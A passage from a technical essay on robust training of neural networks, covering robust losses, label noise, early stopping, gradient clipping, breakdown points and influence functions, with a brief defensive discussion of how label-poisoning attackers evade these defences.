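The curve passes through every point, so its total loss is zero under squared, absolute, Huber or Tukey's biweight loss. Any other polynomial misses at least one point and has a positive loss. Minimizing any of the four losses therefore gives this curve, which equals $-16$ at $x=1.5$ and $-634$ at $x=6$.

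The general argument is just as short. Let $r_i(\theta) = y_i - f_\theta(x_i)$ be the error on example $i$, and let $\rho$ be any loss that is zero at zero error and positive everywhere else. If some setting of the parameters fits every example, then

$$\sum_i \rho\big(r_i(\theta)\big) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_i(\theta) = 0 \text{ for every } i .$$

The condition on the right does not involve $\rho$, so whatever the loss, the global minima are the parameter settings that fit all the data, including outliers. Cross-entropy has no exact minimum, but its total approaches zero only as the predicted probability of every recorded label, including the wrong ones, approaches 1.

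Trimming does add new minima. If we drop the worst-fitted of the six points and sum the loss over the other five, the line $y=x$ has a trimmed loss of zero. But so does

$$x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)$$

for every number $c$, and so does any polynomial of this degree that passes through the bad point and four of the good ones. The trimmed loss gives no reason to prefer $y=x$ to the others. Rousseeuw's breakdown proof relied on the fact that a badly wrong fit with $p$ coefficients can match at most $p-1$ good points. Here $p$ is 6 and there are only five good points, so a badly wrong fit can match them all.

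*Outlier-robust neural network training* (Okuno and Yagishita, 2023) shows the effect on the wave-shaped surface $\sin(2x_1)\cos(2x_2)$ with outliers added. Networks trained with Huber's or Tukey's loss fit the outliers, and the paper reports that the trimmed loss alone does not prevent this either. Its remedy combines trimming with a penalty on non-smooth functions.

The argument concerns global minima, but training can stop elsewhere. With the biweight, a data point whose error exceeds the cutoff contributes nothing to the gradient, so the line $y=x$ is a stationary point even with six coefficients. Whether gradient descent stops there depends on where it starts and what it fits along the way.

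### Gradient filters at an exact fit

The gradient of one example's loss is

$$g_i = -\rho'(r_i)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i).$$

The squared, Huber and biweight losses all have $\rho'(0)=0$, so when the model fits every example exactly, every gradient $g_i$ is zero. The outlier scores that Sever computes from these gradients are then also zero, so its filter deletes nothing and returns the fitted model.

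The gradient can be nonzero on fresh data. A new clean point at $x = 1.5$, $y = 1.5$ lies 17.5 above the fitted polynomial, and its squared-loss gradient (with the factor ½) has length 178. This does not contradict Sever's theorem, which requires the good examples' average gradient to be close to the expected gradient on clean data. That condition fails here because an exact fit makes the average zero, however large the expected gradient is.

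With cross-entropy, the gradients shrink towards zero without reaching it. Rescaling them and filtering by relative size is unreliable because the ranking would depend on the small error that remains, which need not be larger for an outlier than for a rare or difficult clean example. Filtering earlier in training avoids this problem if the outliers stand out at that point.

### Networks that fit random labels

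In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether real networks can fit every example. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the step sizes or other settings. Without regularisation, a small version of the convolutional network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Trained the same way on the true labels, the network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.

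The fit was still perfect when random pixels replaced the images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced this only to about 90%. With weight decay, however, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ parameters to fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters. The construction uses $d$ parameters to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. It then gives each point a hidden unit that outputs zero to the left of a threshold placed just before that point. We can set the $n$ output weights one at a time from left to right, because each new unit changes the output only at its own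 point and at points further right.

If only some of the labels are random, the network still fits every label, and the test error rises steadily with the share of random labels. So an exact fit to wrong labels need not be as damaging as it is for the polynomial. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle, which is that the learning algorithm generalises well without having a simple model class. The network fits the random labels, so an inability to fit noise cannot explain why it generalises well.

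### Reweighting has little lasting effect

Many defences give suspicious examples a smaller weight instead of deleting them. If the weights $w_i$ are positive, the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\rho(r_i)$ is zero exactly when every error is zero, so reweighting again leaves the global minima unchanged.

With cross-entropy, no finite parameters minimize the loss, and the outcome depends on how gradient descent approaches zero loss. Earlier theory shows that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a flat boundary can separate, its parameters grow without limit while the boundary settles on the one with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on where the points lie. Far from the boundary, an example's loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. Giving the example a weight of 256 changes its loss to $256\,e^{-m} \approx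 e^{-(m-5.5)}$. This is equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from $m$, which matters less and less as the scores grow.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this carries over to deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 17 weightings between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights clearly affected the results early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, while networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which raises it somewhat. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

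A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect of importance weighting, because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also restored some of it, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the effect fades, based on the margins that gradient descent favours. For a defence, the difference that matters in practice is between an example weight of 1/256 and one of zero, because a network can still fit an example with a tiny weight if it trains for long enough.

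### Clean labels first

All this describes the end of training. The usual reply is that networks fit the correct labels before the wrong ones, so training can stop early.

A linear model with squared loss shows why this might happen. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction of the parameter space separately, by a factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The curvature is large for a pattern that many examples share and small for a quirk of one image. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ for the shared pattern and $\lambda=0.01$ for the quirk, the model learns 99.5% of the pattern and 5% of the quirk in 50 steps. After 5,000 steps it has learned more than 99% of both. Randomly wrong labels have no shared pattern, so the model can fit them only through quirks.

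Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found signs that real networks learn in the same order. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time or wrong almost every time, which suggests that some fit simple patterns and others do not. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. They also counted the images that had a close neighbour the network classified differently. There were far more when the network trained on noise, so the function it learned was more complicated.

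Arpit and colleagues found that when they replaced some of the training images with noise, larger networks did better on clean validation data, which goes against the idea that a smaller model would be safer. They suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real images. With random labels on CIFAR-10, however, they found no relation between network size and accuracy.

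Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that, for data from a particular model, gradient descent on an overparameterised network at first fits only the correct labels, even when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. To fit the wrong labels, the parameters have to move far from their starting values, which takes many more steps, so stopping before then gives a robust classifier. The guarantee depends on the path gradient descent takes and on stopping early, because the loss is still lowest where the network fits every label, including the wrong ones.

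To use this, we need to know when to stop. If the noise is uniform, meaning that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, even noisy validation data can tell us. For $k$ classes and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, a network with true accuracy $a$ has an expected accuracy on the noisy labels of

$$(1-\eta)\,a + \frac{\eta}{k-1}(1-a).$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, a network that is right 90% of the time still scores higher against the noisy labels (54.4%) than one that is right 80% of the time (48.9%). However, early stopping can make the network miss unusual clean examples, because it also learns those late.

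### Losses designed for wrong labels

Another line of work looks for a loss that wrong labels do not mislead. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss *symmetric* if its sum over all $k$ possible labels is a constant $C$, whatever the network outputs. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss on clean data. With uniform noise, the recorded label is right with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise one of the $k-1$ wrong labels, whose losses add up to $C$ minus the loss on the right one. The expected loss on noisy data is then

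$$R^\eta(f) = (1-\eta)R(f) + \frac{\eta}{k-1}\big(C - R(f)\big) = \frac{C\eta}{k-1} + \Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R(f).$$

The factor in front of $R(f)$ is positive as long as $\eta < (k-1)/k$, so the same $f$ minimises both. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong.

If $u$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, the absolute error is $2-2u$. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss is symmetric, because its sum over all $k$ labels is always $2k-2$. In Ghosh and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, 60% noise cut accuracy from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy, and from 78.1% to 53.3% with absolute error.

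The theorem is about *expected* loss, so it doesn't conflict with the argument that all losses have the same minima. In expectation, the same picture of a cat comes with the label "cat" most often and with each other label sometimes. No network can match all of these labels at once, so it does best by choosing the most common one. In a training set, the picture usually appears once, with one label, and a large network can fit that label even if it is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also have a theorem for finite samples, but its error bound vanishes only when the number of examples far exceeds the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the model can label in every possible way. A network that can fit any labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of training examples.

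Absolute error nevertheless helped in the experiments, probably again because of the path training takes. A network turns its raw outputs, called *logits*, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. An example pulls on the logit of its recorded label with strength $1-u$ under cross-entropy and, leaving out a factor of 2, $u(1-u)$ under absolute error. When the network finds the recorded label very unlikely, $u$ is near 0, so the pull is close to 1 under cross-entropy but close to 0 under absolute error, much like the pull of a distant point under the biweight.

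For the same reason, absolute error trains slowly. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so at the start every example changes the network very little, whether its label is right or wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With absolute error, its best accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29%, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven passes.

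Their *generalised cross-entropy* is a compromise,

$$\ell_q(u) = \frac{1-u^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1 .$$

At $q=1$ this is half the absolute error, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Its pull is $u^q(1-u)$.

| Probability $u$ of the recorded label | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, generalised ($q=0.7$) | Pull, half the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
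| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, generalised cross-entropy delayed the fitting of wrong labels but did not prevent it. With 40% uniform label noise, it reached 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% on CIFAR-100, against 81.9% and 48.2% for cross-entropy. These figures came from the training pass with the best validation accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu also trained a smaller network for 100 passes and reported its accuracy at the end. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, that network reached only 64.8% with generalised cross-entropy, against 62.4% with cross-entropy.

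A truncated version did much better in that test, at 79.1%. It is a form of trimming that drops every example whose recorded label has a predicted probability below one half. Zhang and Sabuncu first trained on all the data, then chose which examples to drop and repeated the choice every ten passes. In their main experiments, they chose using the network from the pass with the best validation accuracy. The trimmed loss does not by itself favor clean examples, but choosing with a network that has not yet fitted the wrong labels can favor them.

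Newer losses use the same approach. Any loss becomes symmetric if we subtract its average over all labels, because the sum over labels is then zero. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a general method for making losses symmetric and applies it to generalised cross-entropy. It reports promising results on both artificial noise and natural label noise, meaning errors made by the people or programs that labelled the data. Natural noise is a more demanding test because the theory best covers artificial uniform noise.

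### Why gradient clipping is not a cure

*Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a set length, and practitioners use it to keep training stable. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that clipping does not in general limit the harm from a wrong label, although it seems as if it should.

For a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, gradient clipping has the same effect as replacing the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) with one that becomes linear for large errors, like Huber's loss. This loss is still convex and grows without limit, so a badly fitted example continues to influence the classifier. Menon and colleagues prove that for some data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, uniform label noise makes the classifier that minimizes this loss no better than guessing. When training uses batches,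 clipping scales down the gradient of the whole batch, so a mislabelled example still contributes the same share of that gradient.

Their alternative limits only one factor of the gradient. The gradient of $-\log u$ is the gradient of $u$ multiplied by $-1/u$, and the factor $1/u$ is what gives unlikely labels so much weight. *Partial Huberisation* caps it at a number $\tau$:

$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} -\log u & \text{if } u > 1/\tau,\\ -\tau u + \log\tau + 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

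With $\tau=10$, an example with $u=0.01$ has a pull of 0.10 instead of 0.99. The loss is now bounded, and Menon and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the best classifier for clean data can do on noisy data than the best classifier for noisy data.

Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50. The table gives their percentage test accuracies at three levels of uniform noise. For partial Huberisation, $\tau$ was 2 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100.

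| Loss | CIFAR-10, 0% | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-100, 0% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8 | 67.8 | 44.0 | 75.4 | 45.8 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy with clipping | 89.3 | 78.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| Absolute error | 94.1 | 86.0 | 58.6 | 13.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 95.3 | 82.4 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy | 94.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 43.1 | 24.3 |

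On CIFAR-10, the final accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy is not far above the share of correct training labels (60% and 40% in the noisy columns). Copying the label of a very similar training image would be right about that often, so the result is consistent with a network that has memorised its labels.

In the replication, clipping did far better on CIFAR-10 than Menon and colleagues had reported. At 60% noise, they had found 44.2% accuracy with clipping and 40.6% without. But the same clipping threshold ruined training on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels. Partial Huberisation is also sensitive to its threshold $\tau$. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than plain cross-entropy at $\tau=10$, while at $\tau=50$ it matched cross-entropy on clean labels and was slightly better on noisy ones. Menon and colleagues had noted that their negative result is a worst case and that clipping may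 do better on real data. The replication supports this, but it also shows that clipping helps only when its threshold suits the data.

Other work clips different quantities. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on the finding that the limit should apply to the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the length of the logit vector. Bounded logits keep every predicted probability away from 0 and 1, so the loss on an example can neither approach zero nor grow without limit. This removes one premise of the argument about shared minima, but the network can still rank a wrong label first on every mislabelled image.

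### Random noise and chosen corruption

Nearly all these results assume that labels go wrong at random. The advantage of robust losses shrinks when the errors favour particular classes. Zhang and Sabuncu also relabelled CIFAR-10 images as similar classes, such as cats as dogs and trucks as cars. With 40% of the images in the affected classes relabelled, generalised cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy, below the 80.1% for plain cross-entropy. The truncated version reached 82.3%, and a method given the true rate of each kind of mistake reached 88.1%.

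An attacker can also give the wrong examples a shared pattern. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images contain the same small mark and have the same false label. In the linear model, a feature shared by 500 examples has 500 times the curvature of an equally strong feature found in only one. So by the time the model has learned 1% of a feature unique to one mislabelled image, it has learned over 99% of the mark. Early stopping would then keep the attacker's pattern, and a trimmed or truncated loss would treat the marked images as well fitted. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that correlated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data under the learned model.

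The attacker can also concentrate on a few inputs. If 50 of the images show one breed of dog and the attacker relabels them all as cats, only 0.1% of the training labels are wrong, but every label for that breed is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for noise that varies between inputs requires the error rate to stay below $(k-1)/k$ at each input, and for these images it is 1. If the validation images come from the same source, they are mislabeled in the same way, so a network that has learned the attacker's rule scores higher on them than one that has not.

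## What is the breakdown point of a neural network?

In the classical definition, an estimate breaks down when bad data can drive it to infinity. This works well for a mean or a regression slope, since an infinite value of either is useless. But the size of a neural network's parameters is a poor guide to how good its predictions are.

### Large parameters and bad predictions

Many networks pass each weighted sum $z$ through the function $\max(0,z)$, called *ReLU*. A network with a single such unit computes $f(x) = v\max(0,ux)$. Multiplying $u$ by a million and dividing $v$ by a million changes no prediction, because $\max(0,cz) = c\max(0,z)$ for any positive $c$. If training kept rescaling the weights this way, $u$ would grow without bound, which would count as breakdown even though the predictions stayed the same.

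A network's function can also change while the size of its parameters stays the same. With $u=1$ and $v=-1$, the parameters are as large as before, but the network outputs $-x$. Depth makes the problem worse. A chain of 20 ReLU units with weights of 1 passes positive inputs through unchanged. If every weight is 2 instead, the chain multiplies positive inputs by $2^{20}$, or about a million, while the length of the parameter vector only doubles.

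A penalty on large parameters therefore gives misleading assurance of robustness. Okuno and Yagishita point out that a trimmed loss with such a penalty has a high parameter breakdown point even for nonlinear models, but their networks still followed the outliers.

### Breakdown of the fitted function

Stromberg and Ruppert (1989) noticed in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression* that the classical breakdown point depends on how one parameterizes the model. In their example, the parameter is an angle between −90° and 90°. The angle can't go to infinity, so least squares has a breakdown point of 1. If we parameterize the same model by the tangent of the angle, the breakdown point is $1/n$.

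They therefore looked at the fitted values. Let $h(x,\theta)$ be the model's output at $x$, and let $T(X)$ be the estimate from the sample $X$. The breakdown point at $x$ is the smallest $m/n$ for which replacing $m$ points can achieve

$$\sup_{X'} \big|h(x,T(X')) - h(x,T(X))\big| = \sup_\theta \big|h(x,\theta) - h(x,T(X))\big| .$$

The prediction at $x$ breaks down when bad data can push it as far as the model can go. The overall breakdown point is the smallest breakdown point over all $x$ at which the output can vary. It agrees with the classical breakdown point for linear regression, and for least squares it is $1/n$ in most nonlinear models too.

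Shinichi Sakata and Halbert White argued in 1995 that even this definition does not suit every nonlinear model, and that each family of models needs its own. Okuno and Yagishita followed their advice and chose a measure of how much the function varies,

$$C_{k,q}(f) = \sum_i w_i \int \big|\partial_i^{k} f(x)\big|^q\,dx ,$$

where the $\partial_i^k f$ are its derivatives of order $k$ and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. For a single input with $k=1$ and $q=2$, this is the integral of the squared slope. The *functional breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make $C_{k,q}$ infinite. Rescaling the layers has no effect on it.

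### Penalising variation

Okuno and Yagishita train the network by minimising

$$\tfrac12 T_h + \lambda\, C_{k,q}(f_\theta),$$

where $T_h$ is the sum of the $h$ smallest squared errors divided by $n$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the functional breakdown point is at least $(n-h+1)/n$. With 100 data points and $h=90$, no 10 bad points can make the variation infinite.

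The proof compares the trained network with any fixed network $f_0$. If at most $n-h$ points are bad, at least $h$ good ones remain, so the trimmed loss of $f_0$ is no larger than its loss on the original clean data. Its total score is therefore at most a number $M_0$ that does not depend on the bad points. The trained network has the lowest score of any network, so its penalty is also at most $M_0$, and its variation is at most $M_0/\lambda$.

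The definition alone does not rule out adding a million to every prediction, because that leaves the slopes unchanged. The proof rules it out as long as fewer than $h$ points are bad. The trained network's trimmed loss is also at most $M_0$, so when $m$ points are bad, the network stays close to at least $h-m$ good points.

The bound $M_0/\lambda$ can be loose. We can return to the wave-shaped surface $\sin(2x_1)\cos(2x_2)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.001$. If we measure variation by the squared slope, averaged over the surface and the two input directions, the true surface has a variation of 1. Using this surface as $f_0$ gives $M_0 = 0.02 + 0.001$, so the bound on variation is 21.

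The experiments gave better results than this bound would suggest. Each surface had 100 data points, and Okuno and Yagishita replaced three of them with values near 5. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, for a total of 20,601 parameters, or about 200 per data point. The table gives the mean squared error on fresh data without outliers, averaged over five runs. The last column uses second derivatives in the penalty.

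| True surface | Huber's loss | Tukey's biweight | Trimmed loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.634 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| Ring-shaped ridge | 1.031 | 0.413 | 0.040 |
| Stripes | 0.488 | 0.304 | 0.119 |
| Plane | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The results for Huber's and Tukey's losses varied a lot between runs. On the waves, the error with Tukey's loss had a standard deviation of 0.655, larger than its mean. Still, on the ridge both networks did worse than linear regression with Huber's loss, which had an error of 0.130 even though a plane cannot represent a ridge.

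In a separate comparison on the waves, the method's error was 0.064 with both trimming and the penalty, 0.187 with trimming alone and 0.356 with the penalty alone. Trimming alone fit most of the surface well but left sharp peaks at the three outliers, although it could drop ten points. The penalty alone smoothed out the peaks but let the outliers distort the rest of the surface.

These problems had between two and five inputs, and it is unclear whether the method would work for images. The algorithm estimates the variation at random points in the input space. For images, a random point looks like static, so smoothness there would probably help little with real photographs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum, but the convergence proof only shows that the algorithm comes near a stationary point at some step.

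### Breakdown during training

Clipping gradients and stopping training early keeps the parameters bounded, however bad the data are. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, therefore lets training run forever and counts a network as broken if bad data can make its weights arbitrarily large at any step. Werner argues that, under this definition, one bad output value in the training data can break a network trained with squared or Huber's loss, even with clipped gradients. Averaging only the $h$ smallest of the $n$ gradients raises the breakdown point to $(n-h+1)/n$.

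The argument that the weights must diverge under Huber's loss is incomplete. It relies on the bad point adding a constant push at every step, but leaves out the good points, which push back. Their push kept the Huber estimate of the five lengths at 10.0. Divergence is more plausible for a network large enough to fit the bad point and the good ones at once, because then the good points stop pushing back.

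Werner also describes an attacker who can defeat trimming by changing the bad outputs during training. The attacker keeps them slightly above the network's current predictions, so they have the smallest errors. Trimming then removes good points, and the predictions gradually rise without limit.

Werner's simulations covered 15,552 configurations with 10%, 25% or 40% contamination. The networks had a few hundred parameters and were trained on 150 to 1,000 data points. Networks trained with half the data trimmed were among the best at high contamination. Huber's loss did well when Werner rescaled the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and used a bounded activation function, but did clearly worse without rescaling. Okuno and Yagishita got much worse results with Huber's loss, probably because their networks had far more parameters per data point.

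The biweight did poorly for a different reason. In some of the hardest settings, every error exceeded its cutoff after one or two passes through the data, so all the gradients were zero and training stopped.

Werner used the share of runs that failed to converge as a rough measure of breakdown, but this measure can be misleading. Deep networks with squared loss sometimes converged more often on contaminated data than on clean data, apparently because they had fitted the outliers. In some settings, networks with squared loss converged to solutions whose test error was over a million times that of the robust ones.

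### A 50% breakdown point

The strongest positive result so far comes from Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*. A *β-divergence* measures how far the distribution of the data is from the model's distribution, and gives little weight to data that are improbable under the model. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the training loss is

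$$L(\theta,\sigma) = \frac{1}{(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})^{\beta}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta}} - \frac{1+\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta r_i^2/2\sigma^2}\right] + \frac1\beta ,$$

where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary maximum likelihood, which for normal noise means least squares. For a fixed $\sigma$ it has the same shape as the Welsch loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, an error of $3\sigma$ pulls about a tenth as hard as it would under least squares, and an error of $5\sigma$ about one five-hundredth as hard. The algorithm alternates between improving the network's parameters for a given $\sigma$ and finding the best $\sigma$ for the given network.

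Ghosh and Jana say that training breaks down if a prediction at some training input, or the estimated $\sigma$, goes to infinity. They state that the breakdown point is 50% for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (including 1) and zero for $\beta=0$. The theorem covers networks that output a single number, and it assumes that:

- the clean outputs come from the same network with some true parameters, plus noise from a suitable distribution such as the normal;
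- only known symmetries, such as reordering units or rescaling layers, can change the parameters without changing the function;
- the inputs are clean, and the same share $\varepsilon$ of the output distribution is bad at every input;
- the bad outputs move off to infinity, leaving every bounded range.

Ghosh and Jana tested the method on seven simulated functions. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data for one of them, an oscillating curve with 800 data points and a network of 10,351 parameters. The noise has variance 0.01, so no method can achieve an error below about 0.01. The outliers lie an average of 20 noise standard deviations above the curve.

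| Training loss | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
| Huber | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| β-divergence, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β-divergence, $\beta=0.3$ | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Contamination of 30% barely affects the method when $\beta=0.3$, but when $\beta=0.1$ the method does almost as badly as least squares, even though the theorem gives a breakdown point of 50% for both values. Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing $\beta$ by cross-validation with a trimmed error. On three real data sets without added outliers, the best choice of $\beta$ had a lower trimmed error than every competing loss, though on one data set it was only slightly lower than the biweight's.

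### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the *population* loss, which treats every input as having infinitely many outputs. In a real training set, each input usually has one output. If the network can fit every training example, the loss above is lowest when it fits them all exactly, outliers included, as with the other robust losses. The bracket is negative at an exact fit, so the smallest allowed $\sigma$ gives the global minimum. If one output moves to infinity, the prediction at that input does too, so the breakdown point is $1/n$.

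So if the network with 10,351 parameters could have fitted all 800 points, the method worked because training did not reach the global minimum. Ghosh and Jana prove that their algorithm's limit points are stationary, but not that they are good. Most of their other networks had fewer parameters than data points.

The 50% figure also seems to need another assumption. Suppose a network outputs one constant, the clean data are standard normal, and 40% of the data come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, centred at a point that moves off to infinity. This satisfies the stated conditions. With $\beta=1$, and leaving out the constant $1/\beta$, the lowest loss near the clean data is $-0.08$, at $\sigma\approx1.5$. But if the network's output moves with the outliers and $\sigma$ shrinks to 0.17, the loss is $-0.14$. The global minimum therefore follows the outliers at 40% contamination,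 unless we prevent $\sigma$ from getting that small. The lower limit in the experiments was 0.001, which is too low to prevent this. In this example, outliers at least as spread out as the noise would not cause the problem.

The theorem covers only outliers that go to infinity, so nearby outliers can still do harm. Suppose we estimate the centre of standard normal data with $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma$ fixed at 1. If 30% of the data are outliers, they have almost no effect when placed at 10 but move the estimate by 0.73 standard deviations when placed at 2. This doesn't count as breakdown, but a consistent error of that size could easily matter more than one absurd prediction that everybody notices.

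The assumption about symmetries is also stricter than it looks. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output, and no reordering or rescaling connects all these settings. Large networks have many such redundancies. This assumption may matter less than the others, because Ghosh and Jana define breakdown by predictions, not parameters.

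The third assumption means that good outputs are in the majority at every input, so relabelling one breed of dog would violate it.

### Classifiers

A classifier's outputs are probabilities, so they stay bounded. Its parameters can go to infinity, but a linear classifier's parameters do so even on clean data when a flat boundary separates the classes.

Bad data can also ruin logistic regression by making its parameters *small*. Suppose 100 people have a test result $x$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and for 90 of them the label has the same sign as $x$. Logistic regression without a constant gives the label $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-bx})$, and the best slope is $b = \ln 9 = 2.20$. Now add one person with $x = 1000$ and the label $-1$. A positive slope of any appreciable size would give this point a very large loss, so the best slope becomes $-0.003$. The probabilities for the original 100 people are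 now all within 0.001 of one half, and the predicted label always has the opposite sign to $x$. Accuracy on these people falls from 90% to 10%, although the slope has moved by only 2.2.

If $x$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, this attack is impossible, and the attacker needs 81 bad points to reverse the slope, about 45% of the enlarged data set. Pixel values also have a limited range, which gives linear classifiers of images some protection against leverage.

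Under Stromberg and Ruppert's definition, a fit breaks down when bad data can push a prediction as far as the model allows, so the definition still works for bounded outputs. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to 13 points by least median of squares. Moving four points, all to outputs of 0 or 1, turned the curve into a sudden step. The step passes within about 0.0001 of seven of the 13 points, so its median error is tiny. Least squares would break down only if 12 of the 13 points moved, provided their outputs stayed between 0 and 1. With bounded outputs, least squares can therefore have a higher breakdown point than least median of squares, which reverses their usual ranking.

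Jana and Ghosh's *rSDNet* (2026), a related method for neural classifiers, has robustness guarantees for uniform label noise and infinitesimal contamination. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

Under Stromberg and Ruppert's definition, a large network that fits every label has a breakdown point of $1/n$. Changing the label of one training image is enough, because training then pushes the probability of the false label at that image towards 1. Accuracy on other images may hardly change. Mizrahi and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, still did far better than guessing on CIFAR-10 after training with plain cross-entropy on 60% wrong labels. The same kind of network can therefore have a breakdown point of $1/n$ when measured by a single chosen prediction and above 60% when measured by average accuracy under random label errors.

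## Does the influence function still measure what one training example does?

The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when we put a tiny weight on one data point. It describes the effect of that single point, whereas the breakdown point describes the worst that bad data can do.

Classical statistics uses the influence function to bound the effect of contaminated data. If the influence of every possible data point is at most $B$, a small contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ shifts the estimate by at most about $\varepsilon B$. Machine learning researchers instead compute the function for one training example at a time, to estimate how a model's predictions would change if they retrained it without that example. They treat a large influence as a reason to inspect the example, whereas in classical statistics it means that a small amount of contamination could shift the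 estimate substantially.

### Inverse Hessian times gradient

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss with its minimum at $\hat\theta$, and let $\ell_z$ be the loss on one example $z$. If we add a small weight $t$ on $z$, the new minimum $\hat\theta_t$ satisfies

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_t) + t\,\nabla \ell_z(\hat\theta_t) = 0 .$$

Write $\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta + \Delta$ and keep only first-order terms. Since $\nabla L(\hat\theta)=0$, this leaves $H\Delta + t\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta) = 0$, where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat\theta$. Therefore

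$$\frac{d\hat\theta_t}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z(\hat\theta).$$

Leaving $z$ out of $n$ examples means setting $t=-1/n$, which changes the loss on a test example by about $\frac1n \nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$.

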